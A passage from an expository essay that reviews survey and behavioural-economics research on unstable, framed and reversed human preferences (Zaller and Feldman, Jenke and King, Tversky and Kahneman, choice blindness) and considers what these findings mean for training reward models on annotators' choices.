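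In the reporters experiment, the earlier question works mainly through memory, by making people think of fairness. An interviewer can have a similar influence. In 1986 the *New York Times* found that 37% of Black Americans approved of President Reagan, while a *Washington Post* poll shortly afterwards found 23%. The *Post* used Black interviewers and told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. If the contrast explanation of the abortion effect is right, that effect arises at the third step, when people weigh one reason against another they have just considered.

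The difference between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions seems to arise when people turn their attitude into an answer. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether it arises then or earlier, when people locate their attitude. The experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* suggest that it arises when they answer, because people with similar attitudes translated them differently into "yes" and "no". Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled how long people took to answer and suggested that people want additional arguments before they will support a ban. So someone with a mild but steady dislike of the speeches can honestly answer "no" both to allowing them and to forbidding them.

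The word "forbid" may also change how people weigh arguments. In *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants in three Polish experiments read arguments for and against euthanasia, genetically modified organisms or barbecues in public parks. Those asked about forbidding moved further from their original opinion than those asked about allowing.

The order of the answer options can also affect which one people choose. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. When order made a difference, people usually favoured the option they had heard last, especially if the question was hard to understand.

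People's answers depend on the context of a question even when the question gives them the facts. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans figures with small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. Some versions mentioned a Democratic president and others a Republican Congress. When the question named the party they opposed, people rated the same figures about 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale.

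### A sample of reasons

Most of these explanations apply to only one kind of effect. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) wanted a single theory that would also explain why people change their answers when the question stays the same. They started with a national panel from 1980, in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months apart, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Outright reversals were rarer. On relations with Russia, about 13% of the panel switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line, while the other changes were into or out of the middle position or "unsure".

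In this theory, people hold a collection of considerations instead of a stored opinion. A consideration is a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and it may or may not come to mind when a person is asked. Someone asked about defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon or of a foreign threat.

Zaller and Feldman state three axioms. The ambivalence axiom is that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. The response axiom is that people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The accessibility axiom is that chance partly decides which considerations are salient, but people are more likely to recall ones they have thought about recently. Someone who thinks hard about an issue may average many considerations, while someone hurrying through a long interview may use only the first that comes to mind.

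Suppose a woman has seven reasons for a policy and three against it, all equally strong. If one reason comes to mind at random each time she is asked, she supports the policy with probability 0.7. The chance that she gives different answers on two occasions is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

Now suppose that three different reasons come to mind and she goes with the majority. There are 120 ways to pick three reasons from ten. In 35 of them all three favour the policy, and in another 63 two do, so she supports it with probability 98/120, or about 82%. The chance that she changes her answer falls to 30%.

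| Reasons recalled | Supports the policy | Changes her answer on a second asking | Supports it when the question raises one reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 3 | 82% | 30% | 58% |
| 5 | 92% | 15% | 83% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the wording or an earlier question always reminds her of one of her three opposing reasons, and that any other reasons she recalls come to mind by chance. This predictably shifts her answers towards opposing the policy, and the shift is larger when she recalls fewer reasons. If she recalls three reasons and the question reminds her of two opposing ones, she will oppose the policy every time, so her answers would be perfectly reliable even though most of her reasons favour the policy.

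### What a learner could recover

If the model is right, an AI system could learn the balance of this woman's reasons, seven to three, which is stable even though she has no single answer stored in memory. Asking her many times and taking the majority answer would usually reveal which side she leans towards, provided that the questions don't keep raising the same reasons.

The strength of her preference is harder to recover. Under the formula that developers use to train reward models, answers that are 70% in favour imply a gap of about 0.85 between the scores of the two options, and answers that are 82% in favour a gap of about 1.5. The learner's estimate of her preference would nearly double in strength when she had only thought a little longer. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how many reasons she had considered.

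Zaller and Feldman make a similar point about polls. If 55% of Americans approve of the president this month, a different 55% may approve next month. They interpret the figure as a balance of considerations across the country and warn against treating it as a count of people with settled views.

### Asking what came to mind

Answers to repeated questions cannot confirm the model, because Achen would also expect answers to vary around a stable average if people had fixed opinions and the questions were vague. So Zaller and Feldman looked for the considerations themselves.

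In a 1987 telephone survey, 457 people answered questions about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans in May, and 360 of them were interviewed again in June. Half of the people answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half had to "stop and think", saying what the main phrases in the question brought to mind before they answered it. Coders then marked which side, if any, each remark favoured.

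In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early report on the survey, Zaller and Feldman (1987) counted about four substantive remarks per issue among people who had to stop and think before answering. Even the least informed usually made one or two, which counts against the idea that unstable answers come from people who have no thoughts about the issue. Across both interviews, about two-thirds of those who had to stop and think gave at least one reason on each side. On the broader measure in the 1992 paper, which also counts remarks such as "that's a tough question", roughly 75% showed some ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48% of people who only explained an answer they had already given.

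In a May interview, one teacher called for more spending on government services because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher did not mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big. Another person raised much the same reasons in both interviews but weighed them differently, and so gave opposite answers.

The remarks also correlated with the answers, at about 0.4 when people spoke before answering and 0.7 when they spoke afterwards. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have just taken a side may search for reasons to justify it. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that such correlations don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

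Their more demanding test compared people's reasons with the stability of their answers. Among those who explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks were all on one side in both interviews gave the same answer 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time, close to the 50% the model predicts, though only 7 to 11 people were in this group on each issue. The differences were smaller among those who had to stop and think before answering. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to coding errors, which were more common for those remarks.

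The conflict mostly became visible only when they compared the two interviews. How consistent a person's remarks were within one interview barely predicted whether her answer would change, so a person can sound quite certain in one interview and just as certain of the opposite a month later.

Less informed people gave less stable answers when they had to stop and think, and the best informed were no more stable overall. On guaranteed jobs, the correlation between the least informed people's answers in the two interviews was 0.45 for those who had to stop and think and 0.68 for those who didn't. These results contradict the prediction that, if people normally answer from too few considerations, making them think of more should steady their answers, as it does for the woman with ten reasons.

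The comparison was not quite fair, because only people in the second group could say that they had no interest in the question. Of the least informed, 38% did not give an opinion, compared with 4% in the stop-and-think group, so the second group had lost many of the people most likely to waver. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which explaining an attitude made it a worse predictor of what people later did. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons give those that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. If so, thinking longer produces a larger but biased sample of considerations, and asking annotators to justify their choices may not give developers better preferences.

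### Firm opinions that still move

Wording and question order seem to affect more than just people without real opinions. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Krosnick and Schuman in which these effects appeared among all types of respondents. Stark and colleagues likewise found that education made no difference to either of the order effects they tested. Screening out people without real opinions may therefore not reduce the problem.

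The considerations model can accommodate some of this. In that model, having reasons that all support the same answer should protect a person from a leading question, but someone can know and care a lot about an issue and still feel torn. In a 1989 study, Tourangeau and colleagues found that earlier questions shifted the answers of people who called an issue very important but had mixed feelings about it. The shift averaged 19 percentage points and ranged from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Other people did not shift at all.

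Zaller and Feldman's theory accounts less well for effects that enter at the last of Tourangeau's steps. A person whose considerations are stable and all on one side can still say no both to allowing a speech and to forbidding it. The theory also doesn't specify how many considerations people use. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman thought the evidence favoured a single dominant one, while the 1992 version permits one or many. This flexibility is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any rate of switching between answers fits some number of considerations.

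People may already have some answers in memory before they are asked. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued that people often update an overall judgement as they learn things and later recall only the judgement. Zaller and Feldman accepted that this happens with opinions of people, such as candidates for office, but knew of no evidence that it happens with opinions of policies. They doubted that anyone could keep an up-to-date judgement on every issue a pollster might raise.

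### Answers as acts

In *How We Do Things with Surveys*, Neblo, Minozzi and Green object more broadly that Zaller's theory treats people as machinery, and compare it to an arcade game in which a claw pulls a prize from a jumble. They see a survey as a constrained kind of conversation, in which people use their answers to show loyalty, present themselves as good citizens or mock a question they find ridiculous.

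Voting records provide some of the best evidence that people misreport their behaviour in surveys, because they show what people actually did. After Republican politicians criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans who had voted by post told researchers that they had voted in person. Surveys also regularly overstate turnout, and the people who falsely claim to have voted tend to resemble those who really do vote, which forgetfulness would not explain.

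The ratings that Roush and Sood collected might be another example. A Republican who sees unemployment fall under a Democratic president may know that things improved but decline to say so. Or the president's name may remind them of other failures, so that they sincerely think the improvement is too small to count. Only the second explanation fits the considerations model, and Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that deliberate misreporting would conflict with their argument.

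*How We Do Things with Surveys* accepts that reporting what one thinks is almost certainly the most important thing people do in surveys, so the objection limits the considerations model more than it replaces it. But answers given for other purposes are a problem for a learner, because averaging does not remove them. A Republican who votes by post but says he doesn't may give the same false answer every time, whatever the wording. He does have a preference about how others see him, but a learner that took his answer literally would record a preference for polling stations instead.

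## How much instability remains when questions are clear?

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) used 59 surveys to test whether missing opinions and poor questions are the only causes of unstable answers. If they were, people who understood a clear question and had a view on it would answer it the same way twice. Jenke and King conclude that people choose partly at random even when they know which option is better, so neither cause explains most of the instability.

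### The same question twice in one survey

Jenke and King argue that a measure of response instability is meaningful only if nothing relevant changes between the two times a question is asked, people don't remember the first time, and those who drop out before the second are as stable as those who stay. Panel surveys rarely meet all three conditions. Waiting a year gives people time to forget, but also time to learn something new or leave the panel. When the conditions hold, a question with two options should produce at most 50% instability, the rate coin flips would give.

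Their solution, adapted from work by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, was to repeat a question within a single survey. People saw a table describing two invented political candidates and chose one. An example in slides by King and Jenke (2026) lists 13 features of each candidate, including party, age and position on abortion. After a few similar tables, they saw the original pair again. Only minutes had passed, so people had no time to learn anything relevant, and hardly anyone dropped out. They also seemed not to notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 people in Clayton's surveys mentioned it. Jenke and King report in their *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) that people who said they remembered a pair were no better at recalling which candidate they had picked.

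Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. Jenke and King compared this with a 1948 panel in Elmira, New York, which recorded people's voting choices twice, a month apart. Between 11% and 33% changed their choice, depending on what the people who dropped out would have answered. Jenke and King use the midpoint, 22%, to infer that instability has stayed the same for 75 years. The inference is shaky because the midpoint is no more likely than any other point in the range, and a month of an election campaign gives some people good reasons to change their minds.

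The 23% may also include some careless clicking. The candidates usually swapped columns the second time, so someone who clicked on the left both times without reading would usually count as having changed their answer. If one person in twenty did that, they would account for about 5 of the 23 percentage points.

### Better wording and repeated reminders

Jenke and King point out that a biased question can still get stable answers. Putting the word "baby" into a question about abortion may increase opposition to abortion, but by about the same amount each time, so removing the word would not make answers steadier. They are right about bias, but Achen blamed vague questions, which produce errors in both directions.

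Four of their experiments come closer to testing Achen's explanation. They compared older questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, with improved versions from 2008. One old question asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale of defence spending. The new version asked whether the government should spend more, less or about the same, and then how much more or less. None of the four improvements changed instability significantly, and two slightly increased it. But each experiment had only 106 to 120 people, or about 55 per group. With groups that small, chance could produce a difference of some 16 points, so a useful improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The one wording that did make answers less stable was far more confusing than anything in normal use, with questions such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

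They also tested whether people change their answers because different considerations come to mind each time. If so, giving a person the same reminder each time should make their answers more stable. In the largest of these tests, 1,037 people saw the same pair of candidates twice. Some first read politicians' remarks on the need for young leaders, and others read about character, diversity or the shortage of women in office. The reminders made almost no difference to instability.

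This is weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman's theory than it seems, because a constant reminder can also make answers less steady. The woman with seven reasons for a policy and three against changes her answer 30% of the time if she recalls three of them each time she is asked. If the question always reminds her of one opposing reason, that rises to 49%. The effect of the reminders in the experiment also wasn't constant. Jenke and King report that the remarks about young leaders moved people's choices by 11 points the first time and hardly at all the second. They accept that some of the randomness they describe may come from which considerations happen to come to mind.

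### Hard questions and hurried answers

In another survey, 3,521 people answered questions of varying difficulty, most of them twice. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. About 26% changed their choice of candidate, and 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, which asked them to imagine a seven-point scale and place themselves on it. Jenke and King attribute the differences to complexity, which they measure by average response time.

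Part of the difference comes from the number of options. Moving from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale counts as a change, and someone answering at random would change 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two candidates. Relative to chance, the environmental question is only a little less stable than the candidate question. Gender is a fact about oneself, not a preference, so the steady answers to that question mainly show that people were not clicking at random. The researchers also gave the survey to 1,500 respondents simulated by Anthropic's Claude. The simulated answers were much steadier than the humans', which the researchers took as a sign that few bots had got into their sample.

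For a given question, people who take less time give less stable answers. Instability was about 50% among people who spent two seconds on the candidate table and 22% among those who spent about ten. Beyond that, extra time made no difference. To test whether haste was the cause, the researchers randomly assigned people two, four, six or eight seconds, or unlimited time. Instability was about 50% with two seconds and 26% with six. Distraction seems to matter too. Among people who said they had nothing on their minds before the survey, 21% changed their answer, and the figure was 13 points higher among the very preoccupied.

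Haste and distraction therefore explain some of the instability, but about one in five unhurried people still change their answers. Jenke and King conclude that indifference between the candidates cannot be the main reason, because instability was still about 20% when the candidates differed in all six listed features. This test is imperfect, because candidates who differ in every feature can still be hard to choose between. A voter may have to weigh a candidate from her own party whom she dislikes against an opponent whom she trusts.

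### Three ways to turn a belief into a choice

Jenke and King explain the remaining instability with models from economics and psychology. Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better for a person, but she doesn't know which. Let π be her estimate of the probability that A is better. Let C be her choice, 1 for A and 0 for B. The models differ in how she gets from π to C.

| Model | Rule | How often she changes her answer if π = 0.7 |
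|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | C = 1 if π > 0.5, otherwise 0 | Never |
| Random utility | C = 1 if π + η > 0.5, otherwise 0 | Depends on the size of η |
| Probability matching | C = 1 with probability π | 42% |

In the expected utility model, she always picks the option she thinks is more likely to be better. The random utility model adds η, a disturbance that averages zero and takes a new value at each choice, so she sometimes picks B by mistake. If η has a logistic distribution, this model has the same form as the formula developers use to train reward models. In probability matching, she picks A with probability π, her estimate of the chance that A is better. If π is 0.7, matching gives her the better option only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always picking A would give it to her 70% of the time.

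In both of the models with randomness, she picks A with some probability p each time. A switch can go in either direction, so

instability = 2p(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.23 gives p = (1 + √(1 − 2 × 0.23)) / 2, or about 0.87. If p were the same for everyone, each person would pick her favoured option about 87% of the time.

But people probably aren't alike, and other mixtures produce the same average. If 46% of people answered by coin flip and 54% always gave the same answer, instability would also be 23%, and Converse's black and white model would be correct. Asking people twice cannot distinguish these possibilities, so evidence that everyone's answers are partly random has to come from other experiments.

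### Telling people the odds

Choices alone can't always separate random utility from matching either. If η is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, both models predict the same choices. Jenke and King therefore told people the probabilities. In one survey, people voted for four offices, knowing only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country in each office. Someone following expected utility would vote for A all four times. Random utility should give nearly the same result, since people had little left to be unsure about. But 45% split their votes between the candidates.

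Other versions made B the better candidate, changed the odds to three in five or nine in ten, or quizzed people on the instructions first and corrected their mistakes. In one version, people could divide ten votes between two candidates as they liked. Across eight such surveys, an average of 50.5% of people did not choose deterministically, with results for individual surveys ranging from 45% to 66%.

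Dividing votes is not the same as choosing at random, though. A woman who votes for A three times and B once may think B is probably better for one of the four offices, and she might divide her votes the same way again. *Banking on a Bad Bet*, a paper on three experiments, links matching to the expectations people form about a whole series of events, and a ballot with four offices encourages such expectations. Splitting ten votes seven to three is also a sensible way to express a moderate preference.

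The numbers don't fit matching very well either. If everyone matched odds of three in four, separately for each office, about 68% would divide their votes (1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴), well above the 45% who did so in the first survey. The fit is worse in the survey with odds of nine in ten, where people chose twice and the odds switched from one candidate to the other in between, according to Jenke and King's appendix. Matching predicts that 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) would pick the better candidate once and the worse one once, but no result in the eight surveys was below 45%. Perhaps many people were inattentive and clicked on the same candidate both times without noticing that the odds had switched.

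In another of these surveys, people were less consistent when they knew only the odds than when they saw descriptions of the candidates. Seeing only the odds may encourage people to mix their votes in a way that ordinary questions do not.

### Where people looked

Jenke and King also looked for randomness in how people read the question. They used webcams to track people's eyes as they read the same table twice, then measured how far apart the two paths were using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a woman walk one path while her dog walks the other, if both can stop but neither can turn back. The distance averaged 653 pixels among 609 people, for a table 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high. People whose two paths were further apart were more likely to change their answer.

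Webcam tracking is imprecise, so the researchers also filmed one person answering and ran the tracker on the same recording twice. The two paths should have been identical, but the distance between them was 258 pixels. The researchers attribute the rest of the 653 pixels, about 60%, to human variability. One recording is weak evidence for that figure, since the tracking may have been worse for other people.

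The link between eye movements and changed answers is more informative, but it fits the considerations theory at least as well as it fits matching. Someone who looks mostly at the candidates' parties the first time and at their experience the second has different reasons in mind each time she chooses. Even if her attention shifted by chance, both choices could be deliberate given what she read.

### When choices have consequences

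The choices in these surveys had no consequences, and people match probabilities less when their choices do. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid off more often. Large payments, regular feedback and long training each made people more likely to settle on the better option, and many did so. *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* reports a similar difference between two small groups. Compared with matching, the 17 people who received payment and feedback leaned towards always choosing the better option, while the 15 who received neither leaned towards choosing each option half the time.

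Small payments don't eliminate probability matching. In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) paid students two cents for each correct guess about a ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. The students knew this from the start, so guessing the more common colour every time was clearly best. In the last 50 of 300 rolls, those who saw the results guessed it 87% of the time and those who didn't guessed it 78% of the time, even though the results added nothing to what they knew about the die. In another experiment, some students first read a description of matching and of always guessing the more common colour, and 64% correctly said that always guessing the more common colour would earn more. These students then guessed that colour slightly more often than those who had not read the description. Some matching seems to come from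 not thinking of the better strategy.

*To maximize or randomize* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) also found strong evidence of matching with real money. Participants who had taken classes in probability and statistics randomised more than others, so ignorance of probability is not the whole explanation.

Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, found evidence against a claim from this work, quoted by Jenke and King, that people and animals match in virtually any setting. Baboons almost always chose the better option when mistakes meant losing food. By the end, 5 out of 20 humans did so with two options, and 12 out of 20 with three. Removing the financial cost of mistakes did not make people match more, so money was not the main influence. Saldana and colleagues suggest that people match because they are looking for a pattern,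 and stop when a third option makes the search too hard. If so, matching over hundreds of bets may have little to do with why someone gives two different answers to the same survey question.

These results limit what we can learn from the surveys about how people choose a job or a house. They matter less for annotation, where a worker comparing two responses usually gets no feedback about which one she really preferred and no extra pay for choosing it.

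### Are missing opinions ruled out?

Jenke and King reject Converse's explanation mainly because of earlier research. They cite Achen and later statistical work, thousands of replicated survey findings, and the poor record of politicians and advertisers at changing people's minds. In their September slides, they still say that nearly all the evidence contradicts Converse. But survey findings can replicate even when only some of the public have opinions, and three interviews are not enough to distinguish Achen's account from Converse's.

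Their model also assumes that everyone has a preference. It defines a preference as the fixed fact of which option is better for a person, whether or not she knows it. The model would represent someone with no view as having a preference and a π of 0.5.

The main experiments also concern an unusual kind of preference. Nobody had an opinion about the invented candidates before the survey, so everyone had to work out a choice from the table, perhaps using quite settled views about party or abortion. The 23% measures how much the resulting choices vary, which is poor evidence about whether people hold the underlying views.

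### What repeated choices could reveal

If people choose partly at random, a learner should ask more than once even when they have clear preferences. For someone who picks her favoured option 87% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers cuts the learner's error rate from 13% to about 5%. The learner should not copy her choices, because it would then reproduce her errors and pick her less favoured option 13% of the time.

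The proportion of times she picks A, p, might also indicate π, how sure she is that A is better. Under probability matching, p equals π, so a learner could read her confidence directly from her choices. Under random utility, p also depends on the size of the disturbances. When people have only two seconds, p falls to about one half, even for those who would be confident if they had time to read. The survey with odds of nine in ten gives another reason for caution, because people's choices there varied far more than their stated chances would justify.

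People also differ in how much they vary their choices. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people give different answers when a question is repeated, in every domain tested, even when one option is plainly better. Two people who are equally sure they prefer an option may therefore choose it at different rates. A learner could try to use questions with an obvious answer to estimate how much each person's choices vary, then allow for that in other questions.

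Even an accurate measure of confidence would not show how much a person cares about a choice. Suppose one annotator is certain that response A is slightly better than B. Another thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better, but expects that a wrong choice would do serious harm. If each picks A with a probability equal to her confidence that it is better, the certain annotator always picks A and the worried one picks it 70% of the time. The standard formula then gives a gap of about 0.85 between the responses' scores for the worried annotator. The certain annotator's choices put no upper limit on the gap, even though she thinks A is only slightly better.

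## Do choices reveal preferences or create them?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, on the theory that choices reveal preferences. RLHF relies on a similar idea, since annotators mostly compare responses and rarely describe their values. But a choice can only reveal a preference that already exists, and an existing preference should lead to the same choice however the options are described or the question is asked. The partly random choices in Jenke and King's surveys don't contradict this, because a learner can average out random variation. But since around 1970, psychologists have also found variation that averaging does not remove.

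### Saving 200 people or losing 400

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

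Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Each student read only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar matters less than the one before. If the value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number, saving 200 people is worth about 14.1 and a one in three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so people choose the certain option. If the badness of deaths grows in the same way, 400 deaths count as −20 and a two in three chance of 600 deaths as −16.3, so they choose the gamble. The change in wording has moved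 the reference point from everyone dying to everyone surviving. A learner could work out the curve from people's choices, but not which reference point to use.

The framing effect is real, though smaller than it first appeared. In a large replication project published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size. Researchers disagree more about what the effect means. The psychologist David Mandel found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect vanished when he made clear that the numbers were exact. If so, many people were not comparing identical options, and their preferences may be steadier than their choices. But Valerie Reyna and colleagues later found framing effects even with unambiguous wording.

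In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, everyone agreed when the options were presented more clearly. They gave 150 students two decisions to consider together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these students, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Yet the first combination amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The second amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 students saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

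A learner that saw only the separate decisions would infer that people want the worse combination. These students had a stable preference for more money over less, but the original presentation made it hard to act on. Adding up the outcomes does not resolve the disease problem in the same way, because someone who sees that A and C are identical still has to decide whether to gamble with 600 lives.

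### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People's preferences can also reverse when the description stays the same and only the method of answering changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. One pair had a safe bet (a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1) and a long shot (a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2). The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

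The students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they later put a higher price on the long shot. After choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. If carelessness or random error were the cause, reversals should have been similarly common in both directions. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals well either, because students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as consistent students had rated theirs.

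Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people asked for a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. Prices for the long shots were on average $3.56 above what the bets would pay in the long run, while prices for the safe bets were 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning and the possible loss. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, varying the amounts people could lose affected only their choices, while varying the amounts they could win affected only their prices.

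These reversals are a problem for a reward model. Suppose the lowest prices a man would truly accept are $7 for the long shot and $4 for the safe bet. He would then rather have the long shot than $5, and $5 than the safe bet. But he chooses the safe bet over the long shot, so his preferences form a circle that no set of scores can reproduce. A model trained only on his choices would rank the safe bet higher, while one trained only on his prices would rank the long shot higher. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not expose the conflict in either case.

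In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already run a version in which 14 men played the bets for real money, made each choice three times and were told their earlier answers. When the men chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

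The preferences behind these contradictory answers might still be stable. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating their attractiveness than when pricing them. Under certain conditions, the researchers could explain both rankings with the same underlying values for the chance of winning and the prize, if people added the two values when rating and multiplied them when pricing. Suppose a safe bet scores 9 for its chances and 3 for its prize, and a long shot scores 4 and 7. Adding gives 12 for the safe bet and 11 for the long shot, but multiplying gives 27 and 28, so the order reverses although no value has changed. A learner given both rules could recover the values from either kind of answer, but it would still need a way to choose which rule to follow when picking a bet for someone.

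### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Mellers and colleagues also found that changing the mix of gambles people saw altered the level of their judgements but hardly affected the order. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) reported a more dramatic example with ordinary products. They showed 55 business students a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine, a book and some chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each item, and then gave the most they would pay. Each answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

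Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The number was irrelevant, and the students knew where it came from, but it affected what they would pay for all six products. Yet more than 95% of them valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the highly rated wine more than the other wine.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number ends in 25, she could answer either yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she says yes, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her arbitrary first answer then sets the general level of her prices, and her knowledge of wine determines their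 order.

So orderly choices don't prove that people had precise values beforehand. Someone who remembers her earlier choices and avoids contradicting them will look consistent whatever her first choices were. The economist Gary Becker had similarly shown in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product when its price rose.

The stable order in this experiment was also unsurprising, since hardly anyone would value the worse of two wines more highly. The order was less clear for different kinds of product. On average, students in the bottom fifth offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball ($9.55 and $8.64), while those in the top fifth offered less ($20.64 and $26.18). With about 11 students in each group, this reversal could easily be chance, but it makes the experiment weak evidence for a stable order across unlike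 goods.

The price gaps between products changed too, with the average gap between the keyboard and the trackball about $7 in the bottom group and $29 in the top group. A learner could therefore use such prices to predict which of two keyboards someone would prefer, but not whether the better one was worth an extra $20 to her.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012 and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for gambles. The original experiment may have greatly overstated how arbitrary people's prices are. A learner still shouldn't treat a price or rating as an exact measure of value, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that an irrelevant number can triple people's prices.

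### When people defend the option they rejected

Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, but a good explanation may not show that a choice rested on a real preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported evidence of this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

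People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% when counting everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. People explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

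Choice blindness also occurs with things that people know and care about. Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Other teams have found choice blindness in financial decisions and eyewitness testimony. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found it in people who compared AI responses.

In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden strip of paper then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of emails should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. People immediately corrected about a third of the reversals of abstract principles and nearly half of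 those on current issues. 69% of people missed at least one of their two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view.

People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they missed almost a third of the reversals even when their ratings were at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing, so a learner could not rely on these self-descriptions to find people with firm views.

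People in these experiments may still have had reasons for their choices. A participant may pick a face because of its smile, forget which face it was, and trust that the experimenter has handed over the right one. Some explanations in the original experiment support this, because they fitted only the face the participant had chosen. One participant praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Wu also cites research on pupil size which suggests that some people detect a swap without reporting it. Choice blindness is good evidence that people know little about their own choices and how they made them, so a learner should be cautious about treating their explanations as a record of their reasons. It is much weaker evidence about whether they had preferences when they chose.

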